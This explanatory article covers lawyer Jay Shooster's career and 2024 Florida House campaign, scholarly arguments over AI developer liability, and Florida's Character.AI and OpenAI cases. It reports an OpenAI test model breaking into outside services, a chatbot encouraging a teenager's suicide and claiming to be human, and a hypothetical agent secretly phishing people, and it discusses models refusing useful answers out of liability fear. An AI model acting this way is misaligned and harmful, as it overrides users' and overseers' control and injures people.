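# Jay Shooster and the legal liability of AI developers

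## Jay Shooster's legal career, 2024 campaign and statements on AI

Jay Shooster is an American consumer protection lawyer from South Florida. He sued food companies over misleading marketing, ran for the Florida House of Representatives as a Democrat in 2024 and lost, and during that campaign called for the state to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Any such regulation raises the question of liability, or whether the company that trains an AI model (its developer) should have to pay when the model harms someone. This question is already under dispute in Florida, where the attorney general has brought what Rinkerman, in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes as the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Shooster has said little publicly about AI, and his court cases are a fuller record of how he has held companies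 to account.

### Legal career

Shooster studied philosophy and political science at the University of Florida and earned his law degree from New York University in 2016. According to *Jay Shooster*, his author page at the online national security law journal Just Security, he interned during law school at the Justice Department's National Security Division and with the federal prosecutors in Manhattan who handle terrorism and international drug cases. As a student he also worked on policing policy at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and researched human rights law for Professor Philip Alston. He was then a fellow and associate editor at Just Security. He also advised animal advocacy organizations on legal strategy, according to the same page, and this sideline mattered more to his later career.

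He went on to practice at Richman Law & Policy, which sues companies over claims they make about their products. Law360's docket listing, *Jay R. Shooster (Brooklyn, NY)*, includes suits against the cheese maker Sargento and the salmon producer Mowi, both from December 2020, and one against the restaurant chain Red Lobster from June 2021. Henn (2021) reported that a customer in the Mowi case objected that the company sold smoked salmon as sustainably sourced when shoppers had little means of checking. Shooster later wrote in a candidate survey, published in *Jay Shooster* on the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, that his work had led companies to remove numerous misleading claims, but he did not name the companies.

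### How a consumer protection suit works

Consumer protection statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. States enforce these statutes, and private individuals often can too. The Red Lobster case shows private enforcement in some detail, because the court papers are public and the case ran for almost four years. The *Class Action Complaint* (2021), which lists two lawyers, Strugar and Shooster, as counsel, opened the case in a federal court in California on behalf of a customer, Dezzi Rae Marshall.

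Such a suit is based on something the company told its customers. Red Lobster printed "Traceable. Sustainable. Responsible." on its menu cover and promised inside that all its seafood was "sourced to the highest standards." Marshall's lawyers had to argue how an ordinary diner would understand those words, because the legal test is whether the claim would probably deceive a reasonable consumer. They cited the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, which warns companies against unqualified environmental claims because people tend to read far-reaching benefits into them. They also cited a study of how shoppers understand "ecologically sustainable" seafood, in which only 4% of 235 responses treated the phrase as mainly a marketing term.

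Marshall then argued that the seafood's sourcing did not match these promises. The lobster came from the Gulf of Maine, where fishing gear entangles endangered North Atlantic right whales. In April 2020 a federal court ruled that inadequate regulation of that fishery violated the Endangered Species Act, and in August the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, suspended the fishery's certificate. The shrimp came from farms in Indonesia, Vietnam, India and China. Marshall alleged that such farms overuse antibiotics and that suppliers crush or cut off the eyestalks of female shrimp to make them breed.

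Marshall claimed only a financial injury. She had bought three seafood dishes from Red Lobster, and she said she would not have paid the asking price had she known how the chain got its seafood. One diner's loss is a few dollars, far too little to pay for a lawsuit, so these cases are usually class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. The proposed class was everyone who had bought the lobster or shrimp dishes in California within the time limit for suing. The lawyers said that the class had thousands of members and that more than $5 million was at stake, which is the threshold for bringing this type of class action in federal court.

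The suit rested on three overlapping California statutes. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans specific deceptive practices in consumer sales. A customer seeking damages under it must first send the company a letter giving it 30 days to fix the problem, which Marshall's lawyers had done in March 2021. The False Advertising Law covers advertisements that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, are misleading. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business conduct, so violating either of the other two statutes also violates this one. Marshall asked for compensation, punitive damages, repayment of money the company had gained, lawyers' fees, and a court order to stop the advertising.

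Red Lobster asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Law Street Media's *Red Lobster Files a Reply in Lawsuit Challenging their “Sustainability Representations”*, the company argued that customers have already decided on seafood before they open the menu, and that it publishes extensive information for anyone who wants it. SeafoodSource, a trade news site, reported in January 2024 that Judge John Kronstadt had denied the motion and let the suit go forward. A ruling at that stage does not settle whether the menu was deceptive, because the judge takes the plaintiff's alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

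No court settled it. Red Lobster went bankrupt in 2024, and the bankruptcy order released the company from claims of this kind. In May 2025 Kronstadt dismissed the case with prejudice for that reason, so Marshall cannot file it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red Lobster Beats Consumer’s False-Ad Suit Post-Bankruptcy Order* (2025).

The case depended on what the company had promised. If a restaurant had bought the same lobster but printed nothing about sustainability, Marshall would have had little to sue over. A similar suit could work against an AI developer that advertised its chatbot as safe for children when it was not. It would work much less well against a developer that made no such promise, even if its system injured someone.

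### The 2024 campaign

In 2023, Shooster entered the race for House District 91, which covers Boca Raton and Highland Beach in Palm Beach County. The Republican incumbent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman, had won the seat in 2022, when her party did well across the county. The district looked winnable for a Democrat. According to the news site Florida Politics, its voters had backed Joe Biden for president by 4.5 percentage points, though they had also backed the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, by 9.

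In the Ballotpedia survey, he listed abortion rights, property insurance and gun violence as his priorities. His legal background shows most in his answer on insurance. He accused the legislature of handing insurers a billion-dollar bailout while making it easier for them to deny homeowners' valid claims, and he hoped for a seat on the House subcommittee for insurance and banking. He also said he wanted to be remembered for bipartisan solutions to "extremely important and neglected problems," which resembles the language of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find where money and effort do the most good.

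Florida Politics reported that he had been involved with that movement for years, and some of its members donated to his campaign. His two largest checks in the reporting period from September 7 to October 4, 2024, came from Californians in the movement. Eli Rose, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave $8,000. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, gave $5,000.

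Shooster raised far more than his opponent throughout the race. By the end of August 2024, he had collected more than $676,000, including his own loans, compared with just over $140,000 for Gossett-Seidman, according to Florida Politics. In early October, his total passed $800,000 across a campaign account and two political committees. He gave $175,000 of that to the Florida Democratic House Campaign Committee. Ballotpedia lists a lower figure for his contributions, $580,932, but cautions that its numbers may cover only part of the money in a race.

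Shooster's campaign drew early criticism for its out-of-state funding. About a month after he entered the race, the Tallahassee news site The Capitolist published *Upstart Jay Shooster’s HD91 campaign largely underwritten by out-of-state tech, healthcare dollars*. He had raised almost $300,000 by then, and all of his top contributors lived outside Florida. Of the 49 donations his political committee had reported, six came from within the state, and four of those six donors shared his surname. One of the larger donations, $10,000, came from Todor Markov, a machine learning researcher at OpenAI. Shooster did not answer the site's requests for comment. The out-of-state share later fell, but more than half of the nearly 1,400 contributions he had reported by October 2024 still came from outside Florida.

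Rose, Neyman and Markov together gave $23,000 in these gifts, less than 3% of the $800,000, which is too little to show that this was an AI safety campaign. The share from people who work on AI could well be higher, since the press named only a small fraction of the donors and described several others only as working in technology. Florida Politics found lawyers, scientists and technology workers prominent among his contributors in the third quarter of 2023. But his stated priorities were typical for a Florida Democrat that year, and he told the same outlet that voters were raising inflation, insurance rates and women's rights with him.

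Despite the money, Shooster lost to Gossett-Seidman on November 5, 2024, by 44,051 votes to 52,858, or 45.5% to 54.5%. Her margin of 9 points was about the same as DeSantis's in the district two years before. She attributed it to her record in the state capital and to "hard work and knocking on doors," Pollack reported in *The Coastal Star*, a local newspaper. Several Democratic members of Congress and the legislature supported Shooster, and Florida Politics noted before the vote that the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel* also backed him.

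### What he has said about AI

In the Ballotpedia survey, Shooster named AI as a policy area he cared about, after reproductive freedom and the cost of living. "I am also passionate about the regulation of AI in the state of Florida," he wrote. He cited his position as an Artificial Intelligence Policy Fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind and said he was committed to seeing that "potentially transformative technologies like AI are proactively addressed" through policies promoting "safe and ethical AI development." He had gone through Florida's public education system from kindergarten to college, and he wanted that system to make the state a leader in the responsible innovation and deployment of AI.

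That is nearly the whole passage. It shows that he thought the state, and not only Congress, had a role, and that he wanted lawmakers to act early. He wanted AI to be safe and Florida to lead in the technology, but he did not indicate which should take priority if a safety rule drove AI companies elsewhere.

Support for "safe and ethical AI development" is compatible with many positions on liability. Suppose a developer trains a model, a clinic builds it into an app for patients, and a patient follows its advice on a dose of medicine and ends up in hospital. A supporter might want the developer, the clinic, or both to pay, either in every case or only where someone was careless. Supporters might also differ on whether to compensate people who lost money but were not injured. A supporter could also favor strict safety rules without changing liability law, since a state can require testing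 before release without giving injured people any new right to sue.

Web and news searches for Shooster's name found no op-ed, paper or interview in which he argues for a particular liability rule, and no reply to such an argument. The searches did not cover his posts on X or his work since the 2024 campaign, so he may have said more. His years of suing companies suggest some sympathy for plaintiffs, but a lawyer's past cases are weak evidence of what rule he would write for a different industry.

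### The legal terms

The patient in the hospital would look first to tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Its main purpose is compensation, but the prospect of paying can also change how companies behave beforehand. For that reason, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes tort law as one way to get AI companies to adopt safer practices.

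Much of tort law depends on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts recognize many such duties without a statute, such as the duty drivers owe to other people on the road. Legislatures can also create them. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress that Fathom discussed in a post on AI and the duty of care, would require online platforms to protect minors from harm.

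Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that the developer owed a duty, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the injury as a result. Lack of reasonable care can be hard for an outsider to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to verify their safety claims or properly establish liability.

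Strict liability removes that step by making defendants liable for harm whether or not they were careless. The textbook case is a company that blasts with explosives and must pay for the damage however careful it was. Under a strict rule, the patient would still have to prove that the model's advice caused the injury, but the developer could not use its testing as a defense.

Products liability law holds sellers responsible for harm from defective products, including those with defective designs or missing warnings. The patient's lawyer might argue that the developer should have built the model to refuse questions about doses, or should at least have warned that it gets them wrong. These rules apply only to products, so the lawyer would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is one.

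## Arguments for and against making AI developers liable

Negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has settled whether software is a product, and courts have not added AI to the short list of activities that carry strict liability. Many scholars want strict liability to apply to AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes a "growing chorus" in favor of applying it to all AI, though much of the older writing was about self-driving cars and medical devices, not general-purpose models like ChatGPT.

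### Negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the fullest defense of negligence in his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. His main argument is that strict liability would make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit, with the rest going to users and the public. For example, a developer that must pay whenever someone harms himself using a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine will train the model to "clam up" far more often than is good for everyone else. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to allow the answer was unjustified.

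Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidize AI's benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would still avoid a lawsuit by refusing to answer, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and he doubts anyone could run one.

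He also thinks negligence law needs to change. It mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage, so if a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate wrongs such as fraud) if a person did them.

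Ramakrishnan's other proposed fix would waive the usual requirement that a plaintiff produce evidence of carelessness before a judge lets a jury decide the case. The waiver would apply when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a teenager to kill himself. One test for a malfunction would be whether the same behavior in a human would be a crime or an intentional tort. The jury could then infer carelessness from the behavior alone, much as courts already allow for accidents that rarely happen unless someone was careless. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. The change would most help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness, since many independent AI specialists used to work for the big developers or depend on them for access to models.

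The patient who took the wrong dose might or might not benefit, because Ramakrishnan treats plainly false medical information as a possible malfunction but does not treat a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong as one.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, defends negligence for a different reason: it puts the people who build AI systems under scrutiny. He argues that rules about a model's technical features let engineers distance themselves from the harm. A court applying negligence would ask what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would have known and done. An unpaid hobbyist would have to meet the same standard as a paid expert, and following industry practice would be no excuse if the whole industry was lagging.

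Choi doubts, however, that this standard works where experts disagree about good practice. He suggests that the rule for doctors may fit better. A doctor is liable for departing from the established customs of the profession, and following a respectable minority school of thought is a defense. A similar rule would give developers room to try different methods, but it would also let them set much of their own standard.

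### Products liability

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should examine the AI system rather than its maker's practices, which are often opaque. She sees AI as the latest in a series of technologies that have pushed courts to protect the public. In the early 20th century, the car led courts to let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with, and mass production later led to strict liability for defective goods.

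The classic strict liability case involved a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. That is a manufacturing defect, since the bottle was not made as intended. A chatbot's faults are usually in the design, because every customer gets the same model. Courts at first asked whether a design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now weigh its risks against its usefulness, and many also consider whether a safer design was feasible. This is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care, so "strict" products liability for a chatbot would often resemble negligence.

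The burden of proof differs from negligence in a way that can still help plaintiffs. Under a standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Sharkey would classify AI as a product when companies mass-produce it and it could cause widespread harm. ChatGPT would qualify, while a model customized to write in one law firm's style might count as a service. Ramakrishnan is open to products liability but thinks it leaves gaps. Products liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover harm caused by a model stolen from the developer or one the developer is using internally. It also focuses the jury on the model's design, when the failure may have been something else, such as employees overlooking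 signs that a customer was planning a cyberattack.

### Strict liability for unusually dangerous development

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

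Under strict liability the developer has to weigh that larger question itself, because it will pay for the harm either way. Weil sees two further advantages. People disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, but strict liability does not require them to agree in advance, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless pays nothing. It also protects bystanders, such as someone whose identity a model steals, who cannot avoid the harm by switching to another model as a user could.

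The legal basis would be the rule that covers blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain risky even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a pet tiger. Porcaro (2026) applies the idea to a July 2026 incident in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. An OpenAI model being tested with few safeguards broke into at least four outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible.

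Porcaro acknowledges that the rule traditionally concerns physical harm, not stolen data, so courts would have to extend it to cover such a case. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts are also reluctant to add activities to the list, and they usually stop applying the rule once a manufacturer has sold the dangerous object. Strict liability for AI would therefore probably need a statute.

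Two bills show how different such statutes can be. Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply only to disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would not compensate the patient. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

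Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, has no such threshold. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay the victims if a human would be liable for the same conduct and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would apply to much the same behavior, but would let the developer argue in its defense that it had been careful.

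### The case for limiting liability

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the United States has already tried and failed to make companies safer through lawsuits. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes a California groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. Although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, a jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million. Roundup suits have cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Ball also blames the expansion of tort law for driving vaccine makers out of the market and for raising malpractice premiums 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s.

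These are serious drawbacks, but Ball gives little evidence of strict liability's benefits and says nobody can tell how many lives it saved. He also had to correct the essay because it had overlooked the move away from strict liability for design defects. His history is therefore a stronger argument against Weil's proposal than against negligence, which he treats as a possible compromise.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests protecting developers from lawsuits if they meet industry best practices or accept a central regulator. His more ambitious idea is to replace most tort claims with contracts that AI systems negotiate between developers and business customers. These contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms.

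Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, is more worried about who would make the rules. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set standards for a technology that even its makers don't fully understand. He adds that fifty sets of state rules would favor large companies that can afford compliance teams. Frazier wants Congress to act, though he considers suits such as the Florida case against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted." Weil replies that strict liability gives companies no list of precautions to comply with, so they have the same incentive in every state to make their systems safe. That answers the objection about compliance costs, but states could still disagree about which harms count and who has to pay.

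Another objection concerns free speech. A chatbot produces words, and the First Amendment limits both bans on speech and damages for it. Developers who had to pay for every harmful answer might suppress useful ones too. Courts have long had a similar worry about books. Sharkey describes a case in which readers became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their products liability claim because the book's contents were "pure thought and expression," though it accepted that an aeronautical chart could be a product.

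The objection is strong in the patient's case, because a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose looks a lot like the mushroom book. It is much weaker when an AI agent breaks into a database. It would not protect fraud either, since people can already be liable for fraud they commit entirely in words.

### What a developer would pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $2 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the safeguard is worth its cost.

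The table shows the developer's expected costs, including the safeguard. It assumes that courts always recognize carelessness and make a careless developer pay for the whole harm.

| Developer and rule | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $1 billion, negligence | $10 million | $2 million |
| Can pay $1 billion, strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |
| Has only $200 million, negligence | $2 million | $2 million |
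| Has only $200 million, strict liability | $2 million | $3 million |

A developer that can pay damages in full buys the safeguard under either rule. Under negligence, it then owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the victims bear the remaining $5 million in expected harm, which the developer would bear under strict liability. A developer that expected to earn $4 million after buying the safeguard would therefore release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. Weil would say that the model should stay unreleased because its expected harm exceeds its expected earnings. Ramakrishnan would want to know how much the model benefits everyone else.

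The smaller firm can lose only the $200 million it has. Under strict liability, the $2 million safeguard cuts its expected loss from $2 million to $1 million, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes the whole $2 million expected loss, and the firm breaks even. If the safeguard cost $1.5 million, the firm would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. Ramakrishnan makes this argument with larger numbers, for a developer worth $5 billion facing $200 billion in damages. Negligence's advantage shrinks if juries often mistake careful developers for careless ones.

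One reply is to require insurance. If the smaller firm had to carry $1 billion in coverage under strict liability, a fair premium would be about $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the firm would save $5 million by spending $2 million. This works only if the insurer can check the safeguard and estimate how much it reduces the risk. If every developer paid the same premium, the firm would lose this incentive to add the safeguard. Ball points out that insurers have no accident history for new products and nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. He suggests that collective insurance, like the federally supported system for nuclear power, may eventually be the answer for disasters.

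In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil gives another reply, which is to let people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic," while the company can still pay. Suppose the smaller firm's model is ten times as likely to cause a minor accident that reveals the danger as it is to cause the disaster. An extra $100 million in damages for each such accident would cost the firm $10 million on average, or $5 million if the safeguard halved that risk too. The firm would then buy the safeguard. But some disasters may come without a warning accident, and courts would have to judge how close each accident came to being something worse.

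### Can courts recognize reasonable care?

Choi questions whether reasonable software development can be defined. Experts have argued about it for decades, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because a fairly small group of developers uses similar methods.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can decide liability cases without understanding how a neural network works. In car cases, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about what to release, and fatality rates. They could similarly look at an AI developer's testing and monitoring. This seems right for many ordinary failures, including those of a chatbot that nobody tested with suicidal users.

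Weil raises a harder case, in which a model does something that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself have been careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. But a general-purpose model is useful to millions of people, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that it met that standard. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. However, there have been few suits over such behavior so far, and the best known concern chatbots and suicide, where precautions are easier to name.

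A plaintiff would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Even if a developer tested too little, more testing might not have revealed the problem. Weil considers this a major obstacle. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear and made that kind of accident more likely.

### Who can best prevent misuse?

Sharkey would place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which will often be the developer, even if someone else altered the product. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn after another company's asbestos parts made its turbines dangerous. By analogy, a company that learns that people are retraining its image generator to make sexual images of children might have a duty to add safeguards.

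The developer is not always in the best position to prevent harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The only sure way to prevent that would be to stop the model from teaching programming. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. The university knows its patients and can test the retrained model, so it makes little sense to hold the original developer liable unless there was reason to distrust the university.

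The case for liability depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use and cut people off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Future of Life Institute would therefore make developers strictly liable, for five years after release, for foreseeable catastrophes caused by models whose weights they publish, and would exempt downstream businesses and users. The exemption would protect small firms from contracts that shift the risk onto them, but it would also give them less reason to be careful with what they build. Victims may also never learn which model an attacker used, because the developer has no record of how people use copies on private computers.

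### Does fear of lawsuits discourage disclosure?

A developer that tests its model for dangers may be creating evidence against itself. The results can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. They can also show that the company knew about the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do.

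Sharkey thinks liability brings out information about a product's hazards. Her main example is prescription drugs, where lawsuits have uncovered hazards and given manufacturers a reason to report problems quickly. But drug companies also have to submit clinical trials to a regulator before they can sell anything, so they cannot avoid evidence of hazards by not looking for it. AI developers can more easily avoid such evidence, so the drug example is weaker support for relying on lawsuits alone. Sharkey wants safety reviews before release as well as liability.

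Lawsuits can still reveal information a company would rather keep private. In a California suit over a teenager's suicide, the parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under negligence, such details help decide who wins, and a developer can use a good testing record as a defense. Under strict liability, that record would be less useful to the developer, while evidence that its model causes harm would be more damaging. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule removes the temptation for developers not to look for risks, and that government or credibly neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating them properly.

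## Florida's lawsuits and bills on AI developer liability

Florida judges have begun to rule on two of these disputes, whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. Since then, the state has sued OpenAI, and the Florida Senate has passed a chatbot bill that died in the House, where Shooster had run for a seat.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and characters that users invent. The app was rated for ages 12 and over when he started using it in April 2023.

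Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He mainly talked to bots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked one of the bots what it would think if he came "home" to it right away. The bot encouraged him to come, and he killed himself moments later.

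Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let her other claims proceed. As in the Red Lobster case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, so the order does not establish that the app caused Sewell's death or that anyone was liable for it.

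Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the products liability claims. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the harm came from its design, but not to the extent that the harm came from ideas or expressions in the app. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its bots human mannerisms and did not let users block indecent content. Conway drew on a 2022 Florida trial court decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit alleging that the app's design had distracted a driver who hit someone.

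This distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to a model's answers. Sewell's last conversation consisted of words, but Conway reasoned that such conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken far enough, that reasoning would make almost any harmful answer a design defect, since the developer could have trained the model differently. The patient who took the wrong dose could use the order to argue that the developer should have built in a warning, but the wrong answer itself would still closely resemble the contents of the mushroom book.

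Conway was more tentative about free speech. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its bots to video game characters and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes its own expressive choice when it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

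*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls the ruling a mistake. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory" and notes that the company had no automatic right to appeal the ruling immediately. The critics have a point, because people can get ideas from a chatbot's words much as they do from a book's. But winning on this point would not necessarily have ended the case, because some speech can lead to liability and a missing age check is not obviously speech.

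Conway's ruling on negligence could affect more developers. She held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control, which is enough to establish a duty of care in Florida. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees researched the dangers of such models. Conway also let this research support a claim that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product by supplying specialized computing. This illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure, since a company that had never studied the dangers would have left less evidence.

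The consumer protection claim also went further than the one against Red Lobster, which was about the wording of a menu. Garcia alleged that the bots generated messages insisting they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Conway accepted this as a valid claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A developer that advertises nothing about safety could therefore still face a deception claim over the messages its model sends users.

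The parties later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one give plaintiffs "false hope."

### The state's suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. In his *Complaint* (2026), he accuses them of releasing ChatGPT carelessly and misrepresenting its safety. He says it has encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and addicted children. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, his examples include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive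 conversations with ChatGPT, and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT.

The suit has ten counts. To win the deceptive practices claim, the state must show that OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly. Uthmeier cites posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, an advertisement in which it helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." A private plaintiff would also have to prove actual damages, but the state can seek an injunction or civil penalties without proving them.

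The assurances to parents are the strongest part of this claim, because they are fairly specific and concern a serious danger. A court might treat the line about Ph.D.-level experts as a boast that nobody takes literally. As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Uthmeier cites an international study that found errors in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots and has little to do with whether ChatGPT is safe for a teenager.

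Conway's order should help the state show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, which the negligence claim requires. The state would still have to prove carelessness and causation. Causation will be difficult to prove for the shooting because the gunman himself decided to kill. The state also alleges gross negligence, which requires something closer to conscious disregard of a serious danger.

The strict liability claim depends on showing that ChatGPT is a product with a defect that caused harm. The public nuisance claim requires an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. States used the same theory against opioid makers. The theory suits harm spread across many people, but OpenAI can argue that a suicide or an addiction injures a particular person rather than the public as a whole.

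Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Running the company is not enough to make Altman liable, so Uthmeier alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. Uthmeier makes a separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against OpenAI alone, which would require proof that the company knowingly or recklessly made false statements on which people relied.

Florida is seeking damages, repayment of improper profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are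 under 13. If a court counted 10,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. Penalties go to the state, so they would punish OpenAI without compensating anyone it had harmed.

OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting and maintains that the chatbot only provided factual information (Ars Technica, *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders*, 2026). The first dispute in court was over where to hold the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions, and the case went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

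The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), the court found that state consumer protection claims did not fall under its jurisdiction merely because they relied on a violation of federal law. It also rejected complete preemption, the idea that federal law has taken over a subject so thoroughly that a state claim is really a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

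### The request to halt new models

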